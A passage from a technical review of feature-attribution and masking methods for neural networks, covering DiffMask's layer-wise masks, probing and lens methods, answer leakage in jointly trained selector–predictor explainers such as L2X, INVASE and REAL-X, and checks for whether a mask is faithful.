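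The 24-layer question-answering model showed a different pattern. Its input masks dropped conjunctions and prepositions within the first layer on average, but usually kept proper nouns until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. Nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers in this dataset, so keeping them preserves likely answers. Punctuation shows where sentences end, which probably matters more for finding an answer than for judging sentiment. The masks kept words from the question longer than words from the passage. In the higher layers, they could drop more than 95% of the tokens while preserving the original prediction more than 90% of the time.

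In the passage about where the Broncos practiced, the correct answer is Stanford University, and their hotel, the Santa Clara Marriott, is a competing candidate. The hotel's score stayed high until layers 13 to 16. De Cao and colleagues interpret this as the depth at which the model identifies the hotel as irrelevant. This is a single example, but the average for proper nouns is similar.

The state masks changed at a similar depth. More than half of the states were dispensable after layer 9, and the number of dispensable states rose steeply at layers 13 and 14. The masks kept more states at layers 2 and 3 than at the input or layer 1, a rise that the product of votes would have hidden. They kept separator states at every layer except the last.

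When the model gave a wrong answer, the input masks kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still a candidate. This could be useful for finding near misses, but the wrong answer may simply overlap with the correct one, for example by including an extra word, and the mask would then keep the shared words anyway. The 60% should also be compared with how often the masks keep other names from the passage.

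### Where a noise bottleneck works best

Jiang and colleagues compared layers differently, placing their noise bottleneck after each of BERT's 12 layers in turn and running the degradation test on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB. The bottleneck scored best after layers 1, 8 and 9.

The scores after layer 1 probably reflect the sentiment of each word by itself, because the model has hardly mixed the words yet. The explanation offered for layers 8 and 9 is a finding by Xin and colleagues that stopping BERT there gives results not much worse than a full run. In one review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores at most layers, especially layer 9. In a pair of contradictory sentences, the word "never" stood out from layer 7 onward.

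Jiang and colleagues conclude that layers 8 and 9 contain the most important information for the prediction. The test doesn't quite support this, because it removes words rather than hidden states. A layer therefore does well only if the information it holds about a word is still at that word's position. Layer 12 must contain everything the classifier needs, since the prediction comes from its start marker state. But a bottleneck there would put most of the score on the start marker, and we would learn little about the words by removing that marker from the input. The ranking is useful for choosing where to put a bottleneck but is weaker evidence about where the decision forms.

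### One combined mask for an image model

In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) extended DiffMask to images by applying the vote product to image patches in vision transformers. For a model with L layers, they trained L + 2 predictors. One votes on the patch vectors alone, another on those vectors after the model has added each patch's position, and the rest on the hidden states after each layer. They multiplied all the votes into one final mask and didn't report how it developed with depth, so the paper doesn't show at which layer an image model's decision forms.

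For a test with a known answer, they used a transformer that had learned to count the red squares in a 3×3 grid of colored squares and always got the count right. Since the grid always has nine squares, the model can count either the red squares or all the others, so a faithful mask should keep one of these two groups. In the examples shown, only their method did so consistently.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Nalmpantis and colleagues' method beat the best competing method in one test and lost to it in the other. When they removed the lowest-scoring patches first, the area under the KL curve was 17.4 for their method and 26.1 for the best competitor (lower is better). When they removed the highest-scoring patches first, it was 39.3 for their method and 50.5 for the best competitor (higher is better). They attribute the second result to hard boundaries. Nearly all the kept patches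 have the same score, so the mask doesn't indicate which of them to remove first.

Training was unstable, and some random starting points never led to a useful mask. Multiplying the predictors' votes makes it hard to start with a mask that removes little of the image. With 14 predictors, the combined mask drops 30% of the image even if each predictor keeps a patch with probability 0.975. The initial masks were set to remove about that share. When they removed more, training tended to end with the whole image masked.

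### Does a mask show what the model "knows"?

De Cao and colleagues compare their predictors to probing classifiers and describe the masks as showing what the model "knows" at each layer. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. Probes have a longer history than learned masks, and the objections to them apply here.

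The claim has two parts, each supported by a different kind of evidence. The first is that the output doesn't need a certain token. DiffMask tests this by intervention, running the model without the token. The second is that the model has computed this by layer ℓ. A trained predictor can compute from the states at that layer whether the token is needed, which is the same kind of evidence a probe provides.

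A probe may predict accurately without relying much on information in the model's hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success comes from its own capacity to memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The hidden states can't contain these random tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

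| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large one could have memorized most of them. The comparison between layers is more worrying for a method that reads results layer by layer, because accuracy and selectivity favor different layers. In ELMo, an early language model, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 and 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may have the higher accuracy because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

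DiffMask's predictors have a hidden layer and receive the token's input vector at every depth, so they could learn a list of words to drop, such as "the", without using anything the model computes. The predictor at the input vectors provides a baseline, since the model hasn't computed anything yet. A word list could remove any token that this predictor removes, so only tokens dropped later can be evidence about the model's layers.

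A stricter control would compare different occurrences of the same word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied a similar control to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a reasoning text will help a model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position in the text. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for DiffMask would be to keep the word "Marriott" fixed and test whether the vote on it depends on the question.

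*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because giving each word one fixed random tag doesn't resemble language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and because the best solution to such a task is pure memorization. The paper proposes an alternative measure, which later work found to be almost equivalent to control tasks, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). The disagreement is about how to measure the information in the states, and neither measure shows whether the model uses that information.

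### Information that is present but unused

Belinkov describes the gap between probe and model as a main limitation of probing. The researcher fits the probe after the model has been trained, and nothing connects the probe's success to the model's predictions. In one experiment he reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

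Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and measuring how the model's behavior changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe predicted a property and how much the property mattered for the task.

More recent models also show a gap between what probes can detect and what interventions can change, including across layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied whether the language model Minerva-7B distinguishes true premises from false ones. A probe separated the two best at 32% of the model's depth, with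 an accuracy of 0.77, but intervening along the probe's direction did not control the falsehoods that the model produced.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied which parts of a probe's signal the model uses. For a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the answer for about 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the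 other, the gap narrowed, with rates of 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

A learned mask selected one of the sets of features. It put a gate on each feature, with an L1 penalty, and kept the features needed to reproduce the probe's output. Removing its top 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe. The mask accounted for how active each feature was, which apparently made it a better guide to what the model used, even though it was trained to match the probe.

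Models do sometimes use the information that a probe can decode. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered relations between concepts from four models, then tried to change the models' word predictions by intervening along the same directions. This worked fairly well in two Llama models but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. A good probe result, or a sharp drop in a DiffMask heatmap, is a reason to run an intervention at that layer.

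### A causal check for the hotel example

To support the claim, an intervention has to change what the hidden state indicates about the token's relevance without changing the passage. In the Broncos example, a researcher could run the model on the same passage with the question "Where did the Broncos stay for the Super Bowl?", which makes the hotel the correct answer. They would then copy the hotel's hidden states at layer ℓ from this run into the original run, where the question is about practice, and run the higher layers.

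If the states encode whether the hotel is relevant by layer ℓ, and the higher layers use that information, the copy should raise the probability of the hotel as the answer. Repeating this at every layer would give a curve to compare with the DiffMask scores. If the copy begins to have an effect around layers 13 to 16, the claim about what the model "realizes" there becomes much more convincing. An effect at layer 8 would mean that the mask reflected the information late. If there is no effect at any layer, the predictors are relying on information that the model does not use at that position.

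The experiment also needs a control, such as copying the hotel's states from a run with a different question about practice, because a foreign hidden state can disturb the model whatever its content. De Cao and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Their state masks come closest because they intervene on hidden states, but they show only that the model can do without a state. A state that encodes "this hotel is irrelevant" could be important to the computation and still be replaceable by a neutral vector.

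### Reading predictions directly from a layer

For generative language models, there is a simpler way to look for the layer of a decision. The last step of such a model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Two later methods first correct the state for the layers that it has not yet passed through:

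- logit lens: W · norm(h)
- tuned lens: W · norm(Ah + b)
- Jacobian lens: W · norm(Jh)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and A, b and J differ for each layer. A lens shows which output a state points to, but not which input tokens led there, so it can't replace a mask.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions. They ranked the answer letters at every layer and looked for the layer where the model's final answer rose most steeply in the ranking. (Their printed formula selects the steepest fall, but the text makes clear that they meant the steepest rise.) In Qwen3-4B, this was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On commonsense questions, answers read from the layers before layer 25 were 26% accurate, about the level of guessing. From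 layer 25 on, they were 87% accurate, compared with 86% at the output.

Every curve has a steepest step, so such a layer is guaranteed to exist, much as the curve in DiffMask is guaranteed to fall. The evidence is the size of the jump and its position, which hardly changed between datasets or after further training. But the model might have made its choice earlier, in another form, and only translated it into a letter at the jump. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they tracked only the standard letters. With Roman numerals as labels, the rise was more gradual. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on one dataset averaged 59% from the jump onward and ended at 74%, so the later layers still changed many answers.

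A lens curve can also fall, which the product of votes cannot show. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on a character-counting task to find where later layers suppress a correct answer that is already present. *PatchLens* (2026) warns more generally that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

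The logit lens also fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They trace part of the problem to a choice that also arises in masking, which is what to substitute for the part removed. The logit lens replaces the contribution of all the remaining layers with zero, which may be far from what those layers usually add. The tuned lens instead learns a constant b, along with a matrix A, by minimizing the KL divergence from the model's final output. In a causal test, Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and found that these also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output.

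Training against the final output can make a decision appear to form earlier than it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, reports that when a model works through unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. A DiffMask predictor could make the same error, because its training also rewards it for preserving the final output. It might infer from early clues that a token is dispensable, several layers before the model uses that fact, so drops can come too early as well as too late.

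Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a matrix J instead of training on the output. J is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final states at the same and later positions, computed over 1,000 prompts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while evaluating 3² − 2. The lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of the copied sentence. Swapping the directions for two items, such as soccer and rugby, before the model named its choice put the new item among the top five outputs in 88% of trials, which is a kind of causal evidence the DiffMask heatmaps lack.

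The Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. *U-Space* (2026), which used the lens to study uncertainty, also got its best results in the middle and later layers, and a variant meant to read earlier layers more cleanly didn't help. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already worked reasonably well on GPT-2, so this result is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that the Jacobian correction doesn't always improve on the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses and will give many false positives.

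In another Anthropic experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to near zero in the heaviest version of the experiment, but sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage, the two tasks De Cao and colleagues studied in BERT, were essentially unaffected. If large models handle these tasks in the same way, most of the information behind such decisions never appears in the lens, and masks remain the better tool.

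One experiment in the same paper used neither a lens nor a mask predictor to find the layer at which a decision forms. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors of two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold proportion. The researchers observed this change directly in the hidden states, so the result doesn't depend on a trained predictor that could place the decision too early or too late. However, the experiment measures how the model interprets one word, and the decision about the output may form much later.

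## Masks whose pattern reveals the answer

DiffMask's predictors use the hidden states of the model they explain. Other mask predictors are separate networks that use only the raw input, and researchers have trained some of them together with a new classifier that takes the masked result as input. In that setup, the pattern of kept and dropped parts can reveal the prediction by itself, a failure known as answer leakage.

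### Selectors outside the model

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to produce a mask for a frozen image classifier in a single pass. The network receives an image and a class, and its training minimizes

λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · area − ln f(kept part) + λ₃ · f(removed part)^λ₄,

where f is the classifier's probability for that class. The kept part should be enough for the class, and the removed part should contain no evidence of it. When the class was always the correct one, the network learned to ignore it and mark the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and penalized only the mask's area in those cases. A follow-up, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), withholds the true label from the mask network, since users often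 don't have it.

L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains a selector that keeps a fixed number k of features, along with a predictor that classifies from those features. Both networks maximize the average of

ln q(y | kept features),

where q is the predictor's probability for the label y. In INVASE, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) let the number of features vary between examples and charged for each one:

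ln q(y | kept features) − λ · number kept.

A third network in INVASE predicts the label from the full input. Subtracting its score makes the selector's gradients less noisy without changing the best solution.

In L2X and INVASE, the predictor is a new network trained alongside the selector, as in the rationale models of Lei and colleagues. The target y can be the output of an existing model instead of the true label, but even then, only the new predictor receives the masked input during training.

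### A perfect score from positions alone

Suppose a selector may keep one word of each film review. It reads the whole review, computes the label, and keeps the first word if the label is "positive" and the last word if it is "negative". From "It's also, clearly, great fun.", it keeps "It's", so the predictor receives that word followed by four blanks. The word carries no sentiment, but a predictor trained with this selector learns that a word in first position means "positive". It predicts the label correctly every time, even though the selected words don't explain the label.

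INVASE's penalty allows masks to encode the answer with even fewer words, by keeping none for "positive" and any one word for "negative". With balanced labels, the masks keep an average of half a word per review.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result. Suppose a selector and predictor are trained jointly with a penalty on the number of features kept. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature. A 784-pixel image has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel, more than enough to encode ten digits. It has 307,721 masks that keep at most two, so the selector could also encode finely graded probabilities.

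L2X learned such a code on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received every pixel. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) calls the problem very common when two networks train together in this way.

### Leaving out the feature that picks the branch

The second failure that Jethani and colleagues describe is harder to notice because the kept features are real evidence. Their example is predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

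A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so omitting the troponin value does not reduce accuracy and avoids the penalty for one feature. If every branch uses a different set of features, the best solution for the jointly trained selector and predictor always omits the feature that determines the branch. A doctor would see a sensible image highlighted and might conclude that troponin played no role.

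### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues test for both failures with a separate classifier called EVAL-X:

1. For each training example, toss a fair coin for every feature, and replace the features that come up tails with a value that never occurs in the data.
2. Train the classifier to predict the label from what remains.
3. Freeze it and give it inputs masked by the explanation method under test.
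4. Compare its accuracy with that of the method's own predictor.

The coin tosses are independent of the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which positions are blank. If it receives "It's" and four blanks, its output should match the share of reviews beginning with "It's" that are positive.

The paper's explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way. The selector learns to keep few features while preserving this predictor's accuracy, but its masks are never used to update the predictor. The gates are random yes/no draws, and the REBAR estimator gives less noisy gradients than REINFORCE. BASE-X, included for comparison, uses the same gradient estimator and penalty but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

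The three synthetic datasets each have 11 random features. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the label probability, and the formulas use only the other ten. The table shows how often each method kept the eleventh feature, followed by the method's accuracy on MNIST. The MNIST settings were those that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of full accuracy.

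| Method | Branch feature kept, three datasets | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 92.8% | 56.9% |

The comparison of REAL-X with BASE-X is the most informative because they differ only in whether the networks train jointly. In theory, the joint methods should never keep the branch feature. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete optimization in INVASE and, in L2X, to a k large enough to include the feature without penalty. However, REAL-X kept more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

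The MNIST scores from EVAL-X are less certain than they look. EVAL-X was trained on random masks that keep each pixel with probability one half. These masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and practically never fewer than 300, so the training didn't cover inputs with only one visible pixel. The 11.4% score for L2X is still believable, since one background pixel can't distinguish ten digits. But the gap between 86.7% and 56.9% may partly reflect how many pixels each method kept, and REAL-X has an advantage because its predictor was trained the same way as EVAL-X.

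With 11 features, it was possible to check EVAL-X directly by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets. The scores were close. On the first dataset, REAL-X scored 0.774 with EVAL-X and 0.798 with the separate models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods ranked in almost the same order, though INVASE and L2X swapped places on that dataset.

The last test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X got 54.0% from the same selections, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, so they are weaker evidence of faithfulness.

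### What separate training misses

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers both failures. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of features changes the label's probability even when the values of those features are known. If half of all reviews beginning with "It's" are positive, the word alone gives a 0.5 probability that a review is positive. Knowing that the selector kept only this word raises that probability to 1.

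By this definition, EVAL-X is an imperfect detector. The explanation with the highest possible score never encodes, but an explanation that encodes can outscore one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues show this with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label copies a with probability 0.9 if c is heads, and copies b with probability 0.9 if c is tails. Suppose a selector keeps only a when c is heads and only b when c is tails. Under random masks, a alone gives no information about c, so an evaluator trained on them assigns a probability of ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.7 to the label matching a. The average log-likelihoods are as follows.

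| Features kept | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|
| The copied coin and c | −0.325 |
| The copied coin only | −0.441 |
| Always a | −0.611 |
| Always c | −0.693 |

Keeping only the copied coin scores better than always keeping a, even though it encodes the label, because the choice of coin reveals the branch feature c. REAL-X maximizes the same kind of score minus λ for each feature kept, so keeping c as well raises the score by 0.116 but adds a penalty of λ. If λ is between 0.116 and 0.252, the best solution for REAL-X also leaves out c. Separate training prevents arbitrary position codes, but the penalty determines whether the best solution keeps c.

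Puli and colleagues found that a mask's pattern revealed the answer in an experiment with images where a color determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always kept the photograph that set the label and left out the color. One patch could not include both, so limits this tight make the problem more likely.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of features adds. They used it on explanations from the language model Llama 3. One review read "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and all the words the answer depended on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. STRIPE-X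 relies on additional trained models whose errors can distort the score. But EVAL-X alone is not a safe substitute, because *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that selections built to encode the label can pass the EVAL-X test.

### Explanations computed for a chosen class

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied methods that compute a separate explanation for each class, such as LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. If the user requests an explanation for the correct class, these methods can give low scores to the features that count against it. In their example, a discharge summary contains "denies chest pain", and the patient's chance of readmission is 55%. If "denies" is left out, the chance may appear to be 80%.

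The proof uses two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second, x₂, is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. For x₁ = 0.2, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35. If the label is 1, the method shows only x₂, which raises that probability to 0.5. If the label is 0, the method shows only x₁, and the probability of 0 stays at 0.65. On average, the selected feature predicts the label better than the full input does. A selection computed from the input alone can't achieve this, because it adds no information about the label.

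This leak uses the values of the kept features, so EVAL-X would score the explanation highly. Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck masks show the same effect, since fitting them to the correct label raised the classifier's accuracy.

Using the predicted class instead prevents the true label from leaking, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying and the explanation highlights only the passages that support this outcome, a doctor who reads nothing else will miss the evidence for survival.

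The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to value a set of features by how well it preserves the probabilities of all classes:

value = −KL( prediction from all features ‖ prediction from the kept features ).

"Denies" then gets credit because dropping it moves the prediction from 55% to 80%. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values from this measure for each input, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to predict those values.

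The evaluation compared ten methods on three medical datasets, using the average log-likelihood of the label as the highest-scoring features were added (higher is better). The older methods explained the predicted class.

| Dataset | Best method that considers all classes | Best method that explains one class |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retina images | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated gradients, −1.443 |
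| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

The first and third differences are within the margin of error. The proposed measure removes one way for the label to leak, but it doesn't reliably select better features. REAL-X also failed to train on the discharge summaries with any of the five penalties tried.

The order of the scores can also leak information. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, found such leaks in several standard attribution methods on small logic tasks, where they could list every valid explanation.

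### Random replacements in Hide&Seek

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) found a broader form of leakage in L2X and INVASE. It affects switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. Suppose an ice cream stall makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. A jointly trained selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor learns that zero means warm. The explanation then omits the temperature on the days when it led to sales.

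They proved that such a solution has a lower loss than the intended one, and that it can drop the feature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs. A feature that is positive half the time can therefore be dropped in at least 50% of examples. Unlike the earlier proof about branches, this one also covers numerical outcomes and branches that use the same features. On three synthetic tasks with a switch feature, INVASE kept that feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

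Hide&Seek still trains the selector and predictor together, but it mixes each feature with a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data, rather than with a fixed blank value. The gate sets the proportions. A dropped temperature therefore looks like an ordinary temperature. As in the information bottleneck, the gates can take any value between 0 and 1, so ordinary gradients are enough to train them. The penalty on the gates starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks can learn the task before they have to use fewer features.

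The table shows the share of important features that each method found on the three tasks, then the share of its selections that were wrong.

| Method | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99%, 4% | 97%, 3% | 98%, 4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98%, 15% | 88%, 9% | 91%, 4% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 90%, 4% | 83%, 1% | 90%, 9% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | 44%, 65% | 53%, 57% | 53%, 47% | 3 seconds |

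Hide&Seek and REAL-X kept the switch feature 100% of the time in the median run, while INVASE's misses were nearly all of that feature. When Ellinson and colleagues added it to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of important features found rose to at least 99.8%.

The results were less consistent on records of 30,000 credit card holders, with labels computed from the same kinds of formulas. Hide&Seek had the best combined score on the three switch tasks, but 28% to 39% of its selections were wrong. On one task without a switch, its F1 score was 67, compared with 100 for INVASE. Part of the reason may be that the bills and payments in these records are strongly correlated, so drawing each replacement separately can produce combinations that no customer has.

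Ellinson and colleagues also state that leakage would be impossible with yes/no gates if the replacements came from the correct distribution given the kept features. Their argument treats the set of kept features as fixed, but the selector chooses it after reading the input, so leakage is still possible. Suppose an input includes ten independent yes/no features, unrelated to the label and each "yes" half the time. For a positive example, the selector keeps every "yes" and redraws the rest, so the predictor receives 7.5 yeses on average. For a negative example, it keeps every "no", and the average is 2.5. The predictor can infer the label from the count, even though every replacement came from the correct distribution.

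This code keeps about five features, so the penalty would rule it out wherever one real feature is enough. The code might be worthwhile for images or long texts, where the real evidence is spread over many features. The paper's appendix acknowledges the same dependence on the input for another way of drawing replacements.

### How much of this applies to DiffMask

DiffMask feeds the masked input back through the model it explains, whose weights are frozen. If a mask predictor kept only the first word of every positive review, the classifier would receive "It's" and four replacement vectors, and it could not learn to treat the position as a signal. This blocks the kind of code that L2X found on MNIST. None of the leakage experiments above included DiffMask, so its remaining risks have to be judged from its design.

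A frozen model can still react to the mask itself. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph almost imperceptibly but stops a classifier from recognizing a tabby cat. They also warn that filling a region with green may suggest grass and make "giraffe" more likely. To keep their mask network from exploiting one kind of replacement, they used a blurred image half the time and a random color with noise otherwise. DiffMask's gates drop whole tokens, so they can form fewer such patterns than a continuous mask over pixels. But DiffMask always inserts the same learned vector at a given layer, so its predictor can adapt to that vector.

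Training also adjusts the replacement vector along with the mask predictor. With only one example, the vector can encode the whole answer, and on a balanced dataset with two classes it could still encode one of them. If the classifier labels a sentence made up entirely of replacement vectors "positive", the mask needs to keep no words from positive reviews and only enough negative words from negative reviews to outweigh the vector. An empty mask then means "positive". Similarly, BASE-X encoded the MNIST digits 1 and 7 with a few pixels or none. Running the classifier on replacement vectors alone is therefore a sensible precaution even when the labels are balanced.

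DiffMask is less prone to the leak that comes from explaining a chosen class, because its predictor doesn't receive the label and its KL constraint covers the probabilities of all classes, much like the measure in SHAP-KL.

It has no such protection against leaving out a branch feature. Suppose the review about the resplendent day and the hollow movie ends with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, so the correct label is "positive". By the higher layers, the hidden states may show that "resplendent" is the adjective that counts. A mask predictor reading those states could keep only that word, and the frozen classifier would still return "positive". The mask would be small and the KL low, but the instruction that reversed the sentiment would be missing. The input vectors don't indicate which adjective counts, so a predictor that reads only them has to keep the instruction too. Comparing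 masks across layers can therefore reveal a branch feature that the last mask omits.

Swapping masks between sentences would test whether the positions a mask keeps encode the answer. A researcher could take masks from positive reviews, apply them to negative reviews of the same length, and run the frozen classifier. Masks from other negative reviews would serve as the control. If the masks from positive reviews push the output further toward "positive" than the control masks do, their pattern supplies part of the answer.

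## Testing whether a mask is right

A mask can be wrong even if it has no answer leakage. For most models nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers have to look for errors indirectly. The table lists six checks, starting with those that need only extra model runs and ending with one that requires training a new model.

| Check | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
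| Run the model with hard gates on new examples | The mask drops something the output needs | Whether other masks would do as well |
| Compare with random masks of equal size | The choice of tokens hardly matters | Whether the model used the kept tokens on the full input |
| Remove the kept parts and keep the rest | The rest contains enough evidence too | Whether the output changed only because the input was strange |
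| Train the mask again with other random seeds | The mask depends on chance | Whether all the runs share an error |
| Randomize the model's weights and fit the mask again | The mask doesn't depend on what the model learned | Whether it describes what the model learned correctly |
| Plant evidence that the model must use | The method misses evidence known to matter | Whether the method works on less obvious evidence |

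De Cao and colleagues left agreement with the words that people highlight out of their faithfulness tests because they wanted to find a model's deficiencies, which are usually cases where the model doesn't behave like a person.

### Hard gates and random masks

DiffMask's scores are probabilities, so the researcher first has to turn them into zeros and ones, for example by dropping every token that scores below 0.5. This can break a mask that worked during training. Suppose either "great" or "fun" is enough to preserve the model's prediction, and each has a score of 0.4. The random draws used in training keep at least one 64% of the time, but the cutoff drops both. GraphMask's scores ended up close to 0 or 1, so the cutoff matters less.

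The masked output should match the model's original output, even if the original was wrong. Masking didn't lower the F1 score of De Cao and colleagues' sentiment classifier, but F1 measures agreement with the true labels, so it can stay the same even when the predictions for many sentences change. For question answering, they also reported how often the prediction stayed the same after masking, which is the better measure.

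Preserving the model's output is weak evidence that a learned mask is right, because the mask was trained to do that. Comparing it with random masks of the same size shows how much of its success comes from the choice of tokens. The comparison should use the average over many random masks, because the best of a few hundred often preserves the output too, as random search did in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

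It can also help to match random masks to the learned mask on more than size. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored internal features of GPT-2 small on a sentiment task. The apparent advantage of per-example scores over averaged scores in finding important features came from how active the features were. For text, a mask that keeps mostly adjectives should have to outperform masks that keep randomly chosen adjectives.

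Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran a related test on GraphMask by dropping random parts of what it had kept. The last two columns cover two networks that label who did what to whom in a sentence, one with an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the words in order) and one with only the graph layers.

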